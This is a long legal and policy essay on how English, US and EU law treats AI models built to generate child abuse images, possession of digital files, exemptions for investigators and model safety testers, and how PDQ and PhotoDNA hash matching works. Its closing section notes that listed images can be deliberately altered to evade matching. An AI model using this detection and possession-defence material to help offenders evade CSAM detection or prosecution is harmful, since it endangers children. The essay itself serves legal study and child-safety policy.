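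A model-sharing site falls within the Act's definition of an internet service provider, and it keeps its immunity until it knows that a file is a CSA image-generator. A detailed notice from the IWF or the police would probably give it that knowledge. An anonymous complaint with no evidence might not, and the site would then have to investigate. A trained moderator can judge a suspected abuse image by looking at it, but a conclusive test of a model would mean running it, which could create illegal images. Without running the model, the moderator can still check its description, the sample pictures and the uploader's other files.

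A cautious site will therefore remove any file that attracts a plausible complaint. The site loses little by doing so, and removal protects children if the complaint is right, but it also gives malicious complainants an easy way to take down other people's work. The site's immunity depends on actual knowledge, whereas an individual loses the defence as soon as there is cause to suspect, so a site that avoids looking closely at its uploads may be safer under this section than a user who downloads one of them.

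### The government's assurance to developers

The government responded to AI companies' worries in its factsheet, writing, "This offence will not criminalise AI developers." It said the targets are offenders who optimise models specifically to make CSAM.

The Act contains no such exemption. Section 46A applies to any "person", which includes a company, and the words "optimise" and "specifically" do not appear in the text. The factsheet lists the prohibited acts as adapting, possessing, supplying and offering to supply, but omits making, which the Act includes. The factsheet does not bind a court, which would apply the words of the statute.

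The assurance will be accurate for most developers, because the purpose test protects anyone who builds a general model. It is least reliable for the most careful developers, whose safety teams may deliberately fine-tune their own models to find out how easily an offender could turn them to abuse. Such a team adapts a model for use in creating CSA images, so it would have to prove that it acted to prevent crime, unless it had permission under the Act's separate defence for technology testing.

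For "nudification" tools, which make a clothed person appear naked, Parliament created offences of making and supplying rather than possession. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these new offences. A possession offence would reach far more people, many of them teenagers who have installed an app, and the case for it is weaker where the tool has some use with consenting adults.

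### Tennessee and the European Union

In 2025, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software or technology designed to create AI-generated CSAM. Like the UK offence, the law defines what is banned by its purpose. The main difference is that prosecutors in Tennessee must prove knowledge, whereas defendants in England must prove that they did not know and had no cause for suspicion.

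The Tennessee law must also comply with the First Amendment. A defendant could argue from *Anderegg* that if a man may keep an obscene AI image of a non-existent child at home, the state cannot imprison him for having the software that made it. That ruling does not bind courts in Tennessee, which is in a different federal circuit. The state could reply that software is a tool, closer to the firearms in the *Stanley* footnote than to a film. It would have a stronger case against models that generate images of real children, because the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition* distinguished wholly virtual images from pictures altered to show an identifiable child.

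The European Union's offence, part of a revision (or "recast") of its directive on child sexual abuse, is at an earlier stage. Legislators were still negotiating the text in March 2026 and reached only a provisional agreement in June. The agreed offence includes the word "specifically", which would make it easier to acquit someone who holds a model with mixed uses, but also harder to convict a seller who claims that abuse was only one of its uses. The maximum sentence of two years is less than half the UK's.

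In October the IWF was still urging the EU to act, and it has pointed out that AI-generated abuse images themselves are not yet illegal in every member state. A directive does not create offences directly, so after formal adoption each country will have to write the ban into its own criminal law. For some time, a model may be illegal to keep in one member state but legal in another.

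## Proving possession and knowledge

Prosecutors must prove that the accused possessed the prohibited file. In a drugs case, they may only need to show that a packet was in someone's pocket and that he knew it was there. Possession of a file is harder to prove, because computers and phones constantly make copies that the user did not choose to make, and may keep data that the user believes he has deleted.

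The Court of Appeal's *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018) sets out how control and knowledge are tested for images under section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988. Prosecutors must prove two things:

- The image was in the defendant's custody or control, so that he was capable of opening it.
- He knew that he had an image or a group of images.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant knew what the images showed. The defendant has a defence if he proves, on the balance of probabilities, that he had a legitimate reason for having the image, that he had not seen it and had no cause to suspect it was indecent, or that someone sent it without his asking and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

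This is harsher than section 58 of the Terrorism Act, under which prosecutors must prove that the holder knew what kind of information he had. The Court of Appeal reasoned that Parliament would not have needed to write the defences if prosecutors had to prove knowledge of the content, and that a modern phone holds so much data that nobody could prove its owner knew all of it. It compared the rule to one from an earlier case about a bag of DVDs, in which prosecutors had to prove that the man knew about the discs, but not that he knew what was on them.

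### Web pages and the browser cache

When someone visits a web page, the browser automatically saves parts of it in a folder called the cache, so the page loads faster next time. A person who looks at an abuse image and closes the window may therefore leave a copy on the disk without deciding to save one.

English prosecutors can often avoid arguing about that copy by charging the defendant with "making" an image under the Protection of Children Act 1978. In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a person who downloads an image makes one, because the download creates a new copy. In *R v Smith; R v Jayson* (2002), it held that deliberately calling up an image on a screen is also making, even if the viewer does not intend to keep it. In Smith's case, which concerned an email attachment, the court held that a recipient who opens an attachment does not commit the offence if he is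 unaware that it contains, or is likely to contain, an indecent image.

A similar question about likelihood arose over pop-up windows in *R v Harrison* (2007), a possession case. According to the LCCSA's summary, the jury had to assess whether the defendant knew that lawful pornographic sites were likely to trigger pop-ups containing illegal images.

English sentencing guidelines treat simple downloading as possession, although the charge of "making" an image sounds worse than looking at one. The charge helps prosecutors because it concerns what the defendant did, so they need not show that he still had the image when police arrived.

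A possession charge based on the cached copy alone requires proof that the defendant knew about the copy. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a magistrate had convicted a man of possessing images that his browser had stored without his knowledge, reasoning that the offence did not require knowledge. The Divisional Court rejected that reasoning.

American federal courts reached much the same position. In *United States v. Romm* (2006), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who knew about his cache and could control the images in it. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), the same court refused to count cached images against a defendant at sentencing because there was no evidence that he knew the cache existed. Counting them, it wrote, "turns abysmal ignorance into knowledge". The rule is fair to people who do not understand their computers, but it means two people who visited the same page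 may be treated differently because one of them knows more about browsers.

### Whether looking is possessing

In *People v Kent* (2012), the New York Court of Appeals considered whether a person possesses an image while it is on his screen, leaving aside any cached copy. James Kent was a college professor. In 2007 a student employee checking his office computer for viruses found thousands of sexualised pictures of young girls, and a police examiner later found a page from an abuse site in the browser cache. There was no evidence that Kent knew about the cache.

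A lower court had held that he controlled the page by choosing to display it. New York's highest court reversed his convictions for that page. It held that the cached copy could be evidence that he had viewed the page, but possession required a further act of control, such as printing, downloading or saving. The judges quoted an Oregon decision that compared browsing to visiting a museum, where people can look at the pictures without possessing them.

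Courts in other states, including Pennsylvania, have treated deliberately displaying an image as control over it. One of the New York judges also objected that the majority had made it legal to seek out and view such images. This was a reasonable policy objection, but the statute punished possessing and procuring, and the majority thought it was up to legislators to extend it to viewing.

Congress had already dealt with the problem in 2008, when it amended the federal law to cover anyone who "knowingly accesses with intent to view" material containing CSAM. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly opened the material and meant to look at it, but they don't need a saved file. A cached page is evidence of what he did, even if he didn't know the computer had kept it. Someone who reaches the page through a misleading link lacks the necessary intent. The day after *Kent*, state senator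 Martin Golden announced a bill to add the federal wording to New York law (*Senator Golden*, 2012), and the state adopted the wording later that year.

Canada also has a separate offence of accessing such material, which the Supreme Court of Canada used in *R v Morelli* (2010) to explain why viewing is different from possessing. The majority held that a person possesses a digital image only by controlling the underlying data file. Looking at an image stored on a distant server is therefore not possession, and automatic caching doesn't normally make it so. The court decided by four votes to three that police had lacked adequate grounds for a warrant to search for evidence of possession, and acquitted the defendant.

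Model weights can also be cached automatically. Some popular software libraries download a model's weights into a hidden folder the first time a program uses them, so a person who runs someone else's script may end up with several gigabytes of weights without choosing to save them. Under the reasoning in *Atkins*, that person would not possess the weights until they knew the files were there.

### Deleted files

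Deleting a file usually removes the computer's record of where it is but leaves the data on the disk until something else overwrites it, as an expert witness explained in a floppy disk case reported by Police Professional. Forensic software can therefore often recover files the owner could not open.

In November 2002, police took two computers from the house of Ross Porter, who worked in information technology and had built both machines. They recovered 3,575 still images and 40 films, according to the judgment, which trewmte reproduced in *Deleted data may not amount to possession*, a post on a forum for forensic examiners. Porter had deleted 875 of the stills and seven of the films and emptied the recycle bin. The other 2,700 stills survived only as traces in a picture-viewing program, and retrieving them required equipment that the U.S. government did not release to the public. The trial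 judge told the jury that a deleted file is still a file and that Porter therefore possessed everything on his disks.

In *R v Porter* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person who cannot retrieve a deleted image no longer has custody or control of it, much as if he had destroyed a paper photograph. The jury decides whether he can retrieve it, taking account of his skills and software. An expert who owns a recovery program may therefore still possess files in an emptied recycle bin, even if an ordinary user would not. The judges accepted that this could change as recovery software became more common and more people learned to use it.

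They gave the example of a person who receives abuse images by email, is shocked and immediately deletes them. He knows that a specialist could recover them, but he does not intend to hire one. On the trial judge's view, he would remain in possession for as long as he kept the computer. Such a rule would also remove part of the incentive to delete such images.

The court quashed Porter's two possession convictions, but his fifteen convictions for making images were not part of the appeal. Prosecutors had charged him with possessing the files on the day of the raid. The judges observed that the question would not have arisen if prosecutors had charged him with possession during the period between viewing the images and deleting them.

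Dates matter in American cases too. In *United States v. Flyer* (2011), a federal appeals court reversed a conviction for possessing files in unallocated space, the part of a disk that holds deleted data, because nothing showed that Flyer knew of them or had software to reach them. The New York court upheld Kent's convictions for a video and 132 of the images he had deleted, though it did not hold him guilty over a page that was still on his disk. The examiner's evidence showed that he must have downloaded or saved the deleted files at some point, and prosecutors had charged that earlier possession.

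### Messages that nobody requested

In November 2012, Okoro received an 89-second video of a child over WhatsApp. Police found it on his phone the following August in a "vault", a password-protected storage app. He said he had never asked for the video or watched it, and that it had gone into the vault by mistake.

After a first trial and a successful appeal, a second jury convicted Okoro in 2016 of possessing the video and three extreme pornographic images. He appealed again, arguing that the judge had not properly explained possession. The Court of Appeal held that where a phone automatically saves an unsolicited image, the owner will very probably have control of it, so the question is whether the owner knew he had received one or more images. Okoro had accepted that he knew, and the court dismissed his appeal.

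The court said that nobody can be guilty over material of which he was "genuinely totally unaware". It also said that a person possesses a file he knows about and could open, even if he has never opened it. Suppose a man belongs to a messaging group whose members post hundreds of pictures a week, and one member posts an abuse image while he is on holiday. If he knows that the group's pictures are saved to his phone, he probably possesses that one. He still has a defence if he can prove that he had not seen it and had no reason to suspect it. That becomes harder once other members complain about the post, and he would then be safer deleting the picture than leaving it unopened. The statute sets no number of days after which he has kept it for an "unreasonable time". Deleting the message may not be enough. The expert in Okoro's case explained that the video file stays on the phone when the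 user deletes the message it came in.

The unsolicited-file defence also requires that the file was sent without any request. A prosecutor could argue that joining a group known for sharing abuse images amounts to asking for them. Parliament created similar defences for CSA image-generators, so judges may well apply the same reasoning to a model or adapter that arrives in a group chat.

### Cloud folders and shared computers

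A file in cloud storage is stored on a company's server, but the account holder can usually display it, copy it or send it to someone else, and the court in *Porter* gave these as examples of control. Possession in England therefore doesn't depend on owning the disk. Knowledge may be harder to prove, because many phones upload every new picture automatically and an owner who clears the phone may not realise that a second copy exists. American federal courts have looked for a link between the image and something tangible, such as a hard drive. A defendant might therefore argue that he does not possess a file on someone else's server, although saving a file there looks much like the acts of control listed in *Kent*.

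Shared folders combine these problems. If one person adds an illegal file to a folder he shares with a friend, prosecutors have to show that the friend knew about it. A list of recent changes on the friend's screen would help them, but only if the friend looked at it.

When people share a computer, the main dispute is who used it. Prosecutors in Kent's case could point to a browser profile called "Jim", and to messages signed with his surname that discussed the risk of arrest. If a household shares one login, prosecutors may have to compare download times with emails or purchases that only one person would have made. Other family members may also be liable. A woman who finds her husband's collection and knows the password appears to meet both parts of the *Okoro* test. Nobody sent her the images, so she would probably have to rely on having a legitimate reason, such as keeping them for the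 police.

### What forensic evidence can show

The most persuasive evidence of knowledge comes from things a computer does not do by itself. Kent had sorted thousands of pictures into folders, some named after individual girls, and had deleted the illegal images while keeping lawful ones. His media player's history listed videos whose names indicated abuse, some opened more than once. Together, these facts made an accidental download very unlikely. In Okoro's case, a user had to select a file and then press a separate button to move it into the vault, which weakened his claim of a mistake, although he could have moved many files at once.

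None of this directly shows what a person saw. The examiners could not tell whether or when Okoro had watched the video, or when he deleted others. A cached image shows that a browser loaded a page, but the visitor may not have scrolled far enough to see the image. File names can make the contents seem more or less incriminating than they are, and a date on a file may record an automatic process rather than a person's action.

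The limits are clearest with old disks. In *R v Rowe* (2008), which the Law Gazette's *Computers* summarises, experts could not establish whether anyone had viewed the deleted images, and the defendant did not appear to have the software to recover them. The court found his convictions over those files unsafe. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, describes what appears to be the same case. In its account, the defence said someone had planted the disks, and the judge wrongly told the jury to consider whether the man possessed the disks rather than the images.

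### When lawful files become illegal

The files discussed so far were illegal when they reached the device. From 6 November 2026, people in England and Wales could commit an offence by keeping files that had been lawful the day before. The new offences cover realistic pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation, of penetrative sex between people who are or pretend to be close relatives, and of sexual activity involving anyone who is or pretends to be under 16. The offence covering relatives also includes some step-family and foster relationships if one of the people is, or pretends to be, under 18. The offences can apply even when all the performers are consenting adults.

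The maximum sentence for possession is two years in prison for the strangulation and family categories and three years for the under-16 category. Publishing any of the images carries up to five years, and sending one privately to a single person can count as publication.

The Ministry of Justice published guidance on 16 October, three weeks before the ban took effect. According to The Indian Express' *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026), the ministry described possession as a continuing act, so anyone with an existing copy had to delete it permanently or otherwise get rid of it before the ban began. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reported that this included copies in online accounts.

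The defences follow section 160, with an extra one for people who took part in the act shown. It applies only if the act involved no non-consensual harm and, in the family and under-16 categories, the relationship or age was pretended. The defences offer little to someone who downloaded and watched a clip years ago and did not hear about the new law, because he asked for the image, has seen it, and cannot plead ignorance of the law. His best protection is that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent to prosecute cases about relatives or under-16s. The law firm JD Spicer Zeb's *Guide to UK Pornography Laws 2026* describes this requirement as covering strangulation cases too. The firm also warns people already under investigation to take legal advice before deleting anything, because police may treat deletion as destroying evidence.

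A holder may have a better argument if he never watched the whole file. Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026), written by a defence solicitor, gives the examples of a forgotten collection, a video that turns to choking after the point where the viewer stopped, and a family relationship that is apparent only from dialogue he never heard. For the family and under-16 offences, the Act requires courts to consider any sound or information associated with the image in the holder's possession. So if two people have the same footage, it might be illegal only for the one whose copy has an incriminating title.

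The justification also differs from the one for banning CSAM. Ministers acted after a review by the Conservative peer Gabby Bertin raised concerns that such pornography influences sexual behaviour, particularly among young people. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from Georgia in *Stanley*. The American Conservative's *The UK's Ill-Conceived Porn Crackdown* also criticises the Act for not defining strangulation, and notes that the ministry's description of it as pressure on another person's neck could cover acts much milder than choking.

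According to UA.News' *Britain bans possession of some extreme pornography*, which summarises a Guardian report, Detective Sarah Turner of West Mercia Police said that monitoring compliance with the ban would be difficult, partly because "teen" is such a common search term in pornography. Gerard Smith, who heads her unit, said officers must concentrate on distributors. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, wanted the government to explain that the law's main purpose was to clean up pornography sites, and was concerned by false claims that it provides for monitoring people's phones.

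The new rules will bind sites later than their users. Ofcom said that new duties on technology companies would take effect only after it had updated its codes and guidance, and it plans to consult on these changes in the first half of 2027. The solicitor in Legal 500 noted that the material was still readily available on the main pornography websites. He expects most possession cases to arise when police seize a device while investigating something else. Some sellers have acted sooner. Welingelichte Kringen's *Brits pornoverbod gaat in*, citing PinkNews, reports that one platform blocked British customers from 17 categories of video, including clips they had already bought. A customer who can no longer open a clip on the seller's site has probably lost control of it in the sense used in *Porter*, but he remains responsible for any copy he downloaded.

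## Exempting investigators, platforms and researchers

Enforcing a ban on a file requires handling the file. Analysts, moderators, detectives, lawyers and jurors may all have to look at the same abuse image, and investigators may need to run a suspect AI model to find out what it produces. Without an exemption, many of them would break the ban they are helping to enforce.

Legislators and prosecutors have protected them in four ways:

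- A defence at trial, which the holder raises after prosecutors have brought a charge.
- A published memorandum in which prosecutors and police explain how they will treat people who handle the files for good reasons.
- Immunity written into a statute for certain bodies, such as platforms that report what they find.
- Authorisation in advance, where a minister approves particular people and sets conditions.

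A person who relies on a trial defence learns whether it protects them only when a jury returns its verdict. Under an authorisation scheme, they know before they start work, but the state controls who may do it.

### Defences at trial in the United Kingdom

For a researcher who holds abuse images, the most useful defence in section 160 of the Criminal Justice Act 1988 is having a "legitimate reason" to hold them. The Act does not define this phrase and, unlike section 58 of the Terrorism Act, does not list research or journalism as reasons that always count.

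In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), the case about images in a browser cache, the defendant was a university lecturer who said he had been studying the material. The Divisional Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason, but said courts should ask whether the defendant is a genuine researcher with no alternative to holding the images or is using research as a pretence. It said courts may be sceptical of the claim.

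The defence covers possessing, showing and distributing images but not making them, and English courts treat downloading an image as making it. A researcher charged with making an image has to prove that doing so was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings. A police analyst can prove this easily, but a sociologist who studies how offenders trade images probably cannot, even if a jury would accept that the sociologist had a legitimate reason for possessing them. For CSA image-generators, section 46B likewise protects work against crime but not research in general.

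### The memorandum that protects the IWF

IWF analysts open suspected abuse images all day, and doing so makes copies of them. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025) describes the charity as one of only a few in the world "licensed" to search for this material. Its protection rests more on a memorandum of understanding between the Crown Prosecution Service and police chiefs, first agreed in 2004, than on a licence. The memorandum does not change the law, but it explains how prosecutors will apply the crime-prevention defence to people who deal with images professionally, considering factors such as how quickly they reported an image and how securely they kept it.

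The memorandum works because prosecutions for these offences need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, so a hostile private prosecutor cannot ignore it. Prosecutors can revise it without waiting for Parliament, but this also means it gives less security than a statute, and it offers little reassurance to a small research group that has no relationship with the police.

### Immunity and its limits in the United States

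Congress has given online platforms immunity from most criminal charges and civil claims over the reports they send to NCMEC and the material they preserve for investigators. NCMEC has similar protection for its own work. A platform can lose its immunity if it engages in intentional misconduct or recklessly disregards the risk of injury. It must also minimize the number of employees with access to the images.

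Everyone else has a much narrower defence. A person charged with possession must show that they had fewer than three images, let no one but the police see them, and promptly and in good faith either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to police and gave police access. The defence can help someone who stumbles on an image and calls the police, but not anyone whose work involves a collection of images. It does not apply to a charge of receiving or distributing images.

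Federal law on child abuse images has no general exemption for research or journalism. In *United States v. Matthews* (2000), Lawrence Matthews, a Maryland radio journalist who had previously broadcast a series on the subject, said he had sent and received images online while researching a story. The trial judge refused to let him argue that the First Amendment protected his reporting, and he pleaded guilty on condition that he could appeal that ruling. The appeals court upheld it. Under the reasoning in *Ferber*, the injury to the child is the same whether a reporter or a collector sends the image.

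The case of Dean Boland, an Ohio lawyer who worked as an expert witness for defendants, is harder to accept. To show courts how difficult it was to tell a real abuse image from a fabricated one, he altered stock photographs of two children to look like abuse images and used them as exhibits. Federal prosecutors agreed not to try him after he admitted breaking the law, but the children's families sued, and in 2012 an appeals court upheld an award of $300,000. The objection to his method was strong because the children were real. But he was testing a claim that prosecutors relied on, and the law gave experts no exemption for doing so.

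### Studying a dataset without looking at it

The rules also affect what researchers can find out about AI. LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions, which a German non-profit published for training image models. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Downloading the images to check whether the list led to CSAM would mean acquiring any that was there.

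Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found a way to do it from Stanford University without viewing abuse images:

1. He used scores already in the dataset, which estimated how likely each image was to be sexual, to choose which links to check.
2. He submitted those links to a service that compares images with codes for known CSAM.
3. He searched the dataset for entries similar to the ones that matched.
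4. He reported the results to NCMEC, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully examine such material, confirmed matches where it could.

He identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because many of the links no longer worked and the codes could find only images that someone had already listed. The study also showed that researchers who had downloaded the full image set probably held illegal files without knowing it. Once they read the study, they could no longer claim complete ignorance, and a defence limited to two images would not have helped them.

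LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. It released a cleaned version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of organisations that hold lists of known material. The study had gone ahead, but the law had made the researcher dependent on a few bodies for both the search and the confirmation.

### Why testing an AI model is riskier

Thiel's method works for images that already exist. Someone testing an image model enters requests an offender might use and sees whether the model refuses. If its safeguards fail, the tester has created an illegal image that is not on any list. The tester cannot easily call this an accident, since the test was meant to find out whether it would happen.

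In the United States, the immunity for reporting does not clearly cover a company that produces such images on purpose. The *Anderegg* ruling offers little help, because it concerned a person's possession at home. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, has argued that Congress should create a safe harbour for companies that test their models in good faith. Until it does, a cautious developer can test separately whether a model will produce nudity and whether it will depict children, and infer the danger if it does both. These tests do not show whether a filter designed to stop the combination works.

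British ministers described UK law in much the same way. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) goes further and claims that developers "can't carry out safety testing". The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written by the Home Office, says more carefully that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". The memorandum is probably right, since a developer might persuade a court that a test was necessary to prevent crime, though few company lawyers would want to rely on that argument.

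### The technology testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not itself give testers a defence. It gives ministers a power to create one, which works in stages:

1. Ministers consult the Scottish Government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within their powers, and draft regulations that set out the defence.
2. Parliament votes on the draft. Ministers cannot make the regulations unless both Houses approve it.
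3. A minister authorises particular people or organisations to carry out tests, usually with conditions attached. Parliament does not vote on these authorisations.
4. The tester works within the conditions. The regulations may allow the minister to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation and to charge fees that recover the cost of the system. They may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to breach a condition.

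The Act allows testing for two purposes. A tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, which covers a suspicious adapter that police have seized. A tester may also check whether a technology is capable of creating such material, which covers a general model that its developer is about to release. The second purpose matters more for safety, because it would let a developer find and fix a weakness before release.

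An earlier version of the bill allowed ministers to authorise tests only in connection with child sexual abuse. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government was widening the power to include advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Section 112 now lists the offences that the regulations may protect testers from. In England and Wales, they include making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing a CSA image-generator or a paedophile manual, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults.

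The list has some odd omissions. It includes the new offence on images of strangulation but not the accompanying ones on sex between relatives and on performers who pretend to be under 16. It also leaves out section 58 of the Terrorism Act, so a company that prompts a chatbot for bomb-making instructions and saves the answers must still rely on having a reasonable excuse. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulations, which Parliament must approve.

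The government has named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely testers. According to its memorandum, a minister could also authorise staff in the Home Office or another department. The Act doesn't exclude universities or journalists, but ministers have not mentioned them. In November 2025 the government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design the safeguards, including measures to stop illegal images leaking and to support the people who have to look at them.

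Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026. Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations under them, so developers have no authorisation to apply for and no defence to rely on. A developer whose test produces an abuse image is as exposed as before, and companies are now more exposed. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect the same day, an organisation commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. A head of safety who carried out an unapproved test could therefore make the company guilty.

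The defence will also be optional for developers. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, told the BBC that companies should have a legal duty to test. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would have made providers assess the risk that their services could create CSA images. Parliament did not include it in the image-generator provisions and instead gave ministers a power to impose duties on AI services under the Online Safety Act. Ministers must report on their progress by the end of 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations before then.

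### How wide an exemption should be

An exemption that depends on motive lets offenders claim a false one. A collector can say he is writing a book, and prosecutors may find this hard to disprove if he has made a few notes. Putting the burden of proof on the defendant, as UK law does for images, makes this excuse harder to use, but an honest researcher may then face arrest, seizure of their computers and a trial before anyone accepts their explanation. Most will choose another subject, and the number of studies lost will be unknown.

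Narrow exemptions also mean that only the bodies allowed to examine the files can check what the government and its partners publish about them. The press release announcing the testing defence had a headline about reports of AI-generated CSAM more than doubling, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. According to its notes, each report is a webpage, which may hold one image or many, and the number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The notes also record a rise in the most severe category, which gives the headline some support. A careful reader could find these details, but no outsider could recount the images or check how analysts had decided that they were AI-generated.

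Authorisation could make this worse. Section 111 does not require ministers to publish testers' names or results, give reasons for refusing an applicant, or allow an appeal. A minister who has praised a company's safeguards would also decide who may test them. It makes sense to keep the group small, since each extra tester adds a risk that images will leak, but that doesn't justify secrecy about who the testers are or what they find.

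Thiel's study suggests a partial answer. He could examine LAION-5B without holding abuse images because approved bodies did the matching and confirmation for him. Regulations could apply the same division of work to models. An outside academic or journalist would design the test. An authorised laboratory would run it, destroy the resulting images, and report the number of failures with enough detail about the method for the outsider to challenge it. The outsider would still have to trust the laboratory's count, but could ask a second laboratory to repeat the test.

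## Recognising prohibited files: exact and perceptual hashing

Thiel could search LAION-5B without opening any abuse images because software can recognise a known file from a short code called a hash. Platforms and police forces use the same method. It works only for files that a reviewer has already examined and whose hashes are on a list.

### Exact matching

A cryptographic hash function reads every bit of a file and computes a code of fixed length, whatever the file's size. Identical files always produce the same code. Two different files could in theory share a code, but with a modern function the chance of an accidental match is small enough for investigators to ignore. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical.

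A failure to match means much less, because changing one bit of a file changes its whole hash. People who share abuse images often add text to them or save them in another format, and messaging services alter files automatically (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*). An officer has to look at each altered copy that the software fails to recognise. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, conservatively estimated that Australian police face hundreds of thousands of these repeat exposures a year. Exact hashing has the same weakness for model weights, since fine-tuning a weights file gives it a new hash.

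### How PDQ matches images that look alike

A perceptual hash describes what an image looks like, so small changes to the file should leave it nearly the same. Facebook, now Meta, uses a function called PDQ and published its code in 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, explained that the company wanted smaller developers and charities to be able to use it. Anyone can therefore check how it works. The documentation of one version, on the software directory pkg.go.dev, gives these steps:

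1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert the colours to shades of grey, which leaves only brightness.
3. Smooth the result and reduce it to a grid of 64 by 64 values.
4. Apply a discrete cosine transform. This calculation measures how much of each pattern of light and dark the picture contains, from broad patterns, such as a bright top half above a dark bottom half, to fine texture. Keep 256 numbers for the broad patterns and discard the rest.
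5. Find the median of the 256 numbers. Write 1 for each number above it and 0 for each of the others.

The result is a string of 256 bits. To compare two strings, the software counts the number of positions where they differ, called the Hamming distance. For example, the distance between 10110010 and 10100011 is 2, because they differ in the fourth and eighth positions. Two unrelated images should differ in about 128 of the 256 positions. The recommended rule for PDQ is to treat a distance of 31 or less as a match.

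That number is the match threshold, and whoever runs the system can change it. Raising it catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures that look similar.

Many photographs have a face in the middle or a bright sky at the top, and the bits of their hashes reflect this. Two unrelated photographs are therefore more likely to have similar hashes than if each bit were the result of a fair coin toss. With coin tosses, their hashes would differ in 31 or fewer bits less than once in a trillion trillion trillion comparisons.

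### What is public about PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, is among the most widely used tools for finding CSAM. Microsoft licenses it free of charge, mostly to organisations that deal directly with this material, but has never published the full algorithm. Outsiders know it from a few papers and presentations, and from leaked code that researchers can run without seeing how it works.

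Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, reconstructed the steps PhotoDNA likely follows. The software converts an image to grey, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it computes four numbers from 0 to 255, which record how sharply the brightness changes horizontally and vertically. The resulting 144 numbers are the image's hash. Software usually compares two hashes by their Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their numbers.

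Steinebach knew of no official threshold for a PhotoDNA match, so two companies using the software may catch different shares of the same material. To know how often either company's matching is wrong, an outsider must first find out what threshold that company chose.

### How well matching survives ordinary changes

Perceptual hashes usually still match after the changes that happen when people save and send pictures. Dalins and his colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations. When they converted the images to another file format, 99.96 per cent of the copies still matched, and about 95 per cent had exactly the same hash as the original. PDQ also recognised nearly all copies shrunk to 256 pixels on the longer side, but missed many smaller thumbnails.

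A more recent paper, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), tested hashes, including PDQ, on product photographs altered in 35 ways. The hashes survived compression, resizing and changes of colour or brightness almost perfectly. But across all the changes, with a strict limit on false matches, PDQ found only 49.5 per cent of the altered copies. Both studies found PDQ much weaker against changes to a picture's composition than against changes to its quality alone. PhotoDNA was not tested because its licence allows only child-safety uses.

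Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on recompressed copies of 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. Raising the threshold from 50 to 100 increased the share of copies that matched their originals from about 47 per cent to about 90 per cent.

Researchers have also shown that a listed image can be deliberately altered so that it no longer matches, and that a harmless image can be made to match a listed one. A perceptual match is therefore a good reason for a trained reviewer to look at a file, but it does not prove what the file contains.

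### How many false matches to expect

If a list contains N hashes and an innocent photo has a chance p of falsely matching each one, the expected number of false matches for that photo is N × p.

A long list therefore needs an extremely small p. NCMEC's list has about 12.1 million hashes. If all of them were perceptual hashes, and a company wanted only one innocent photo in a million to match anything on the list, p would have to be about one in 12 trillion. The smallest rate that Kazempourradi and his colleagues could measure, using tens of thousands of test images, was one in 100 million. Testing a claimed rate of one in trillions takes a very large collection of photos, which few outsiders have.

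The second calculation concerns precision, the share of matches that are correct. It depends on the base rate, meaning how common listed images are among the files that the software checks:

precision = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of listed images that the software catches, and f is the chance that an innocent photo matches something on the list.

A service that checks a billion photos, with s at 90 per cent and f at one in a million, will get about 1,000 false matches. If one photo in 100,000 is a listed image, the software also finds 9,000 real ones, so 90 per cent of its matches are correct. If only one photo in ten million is listed, it finds 90 real ones, and about 8 per cent of its matches are correct. A match from the same software is therefore much more likely to be correct on a laptop seized from a suspect than across the family photos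 of a whole country.

### From single photos to whole accounts

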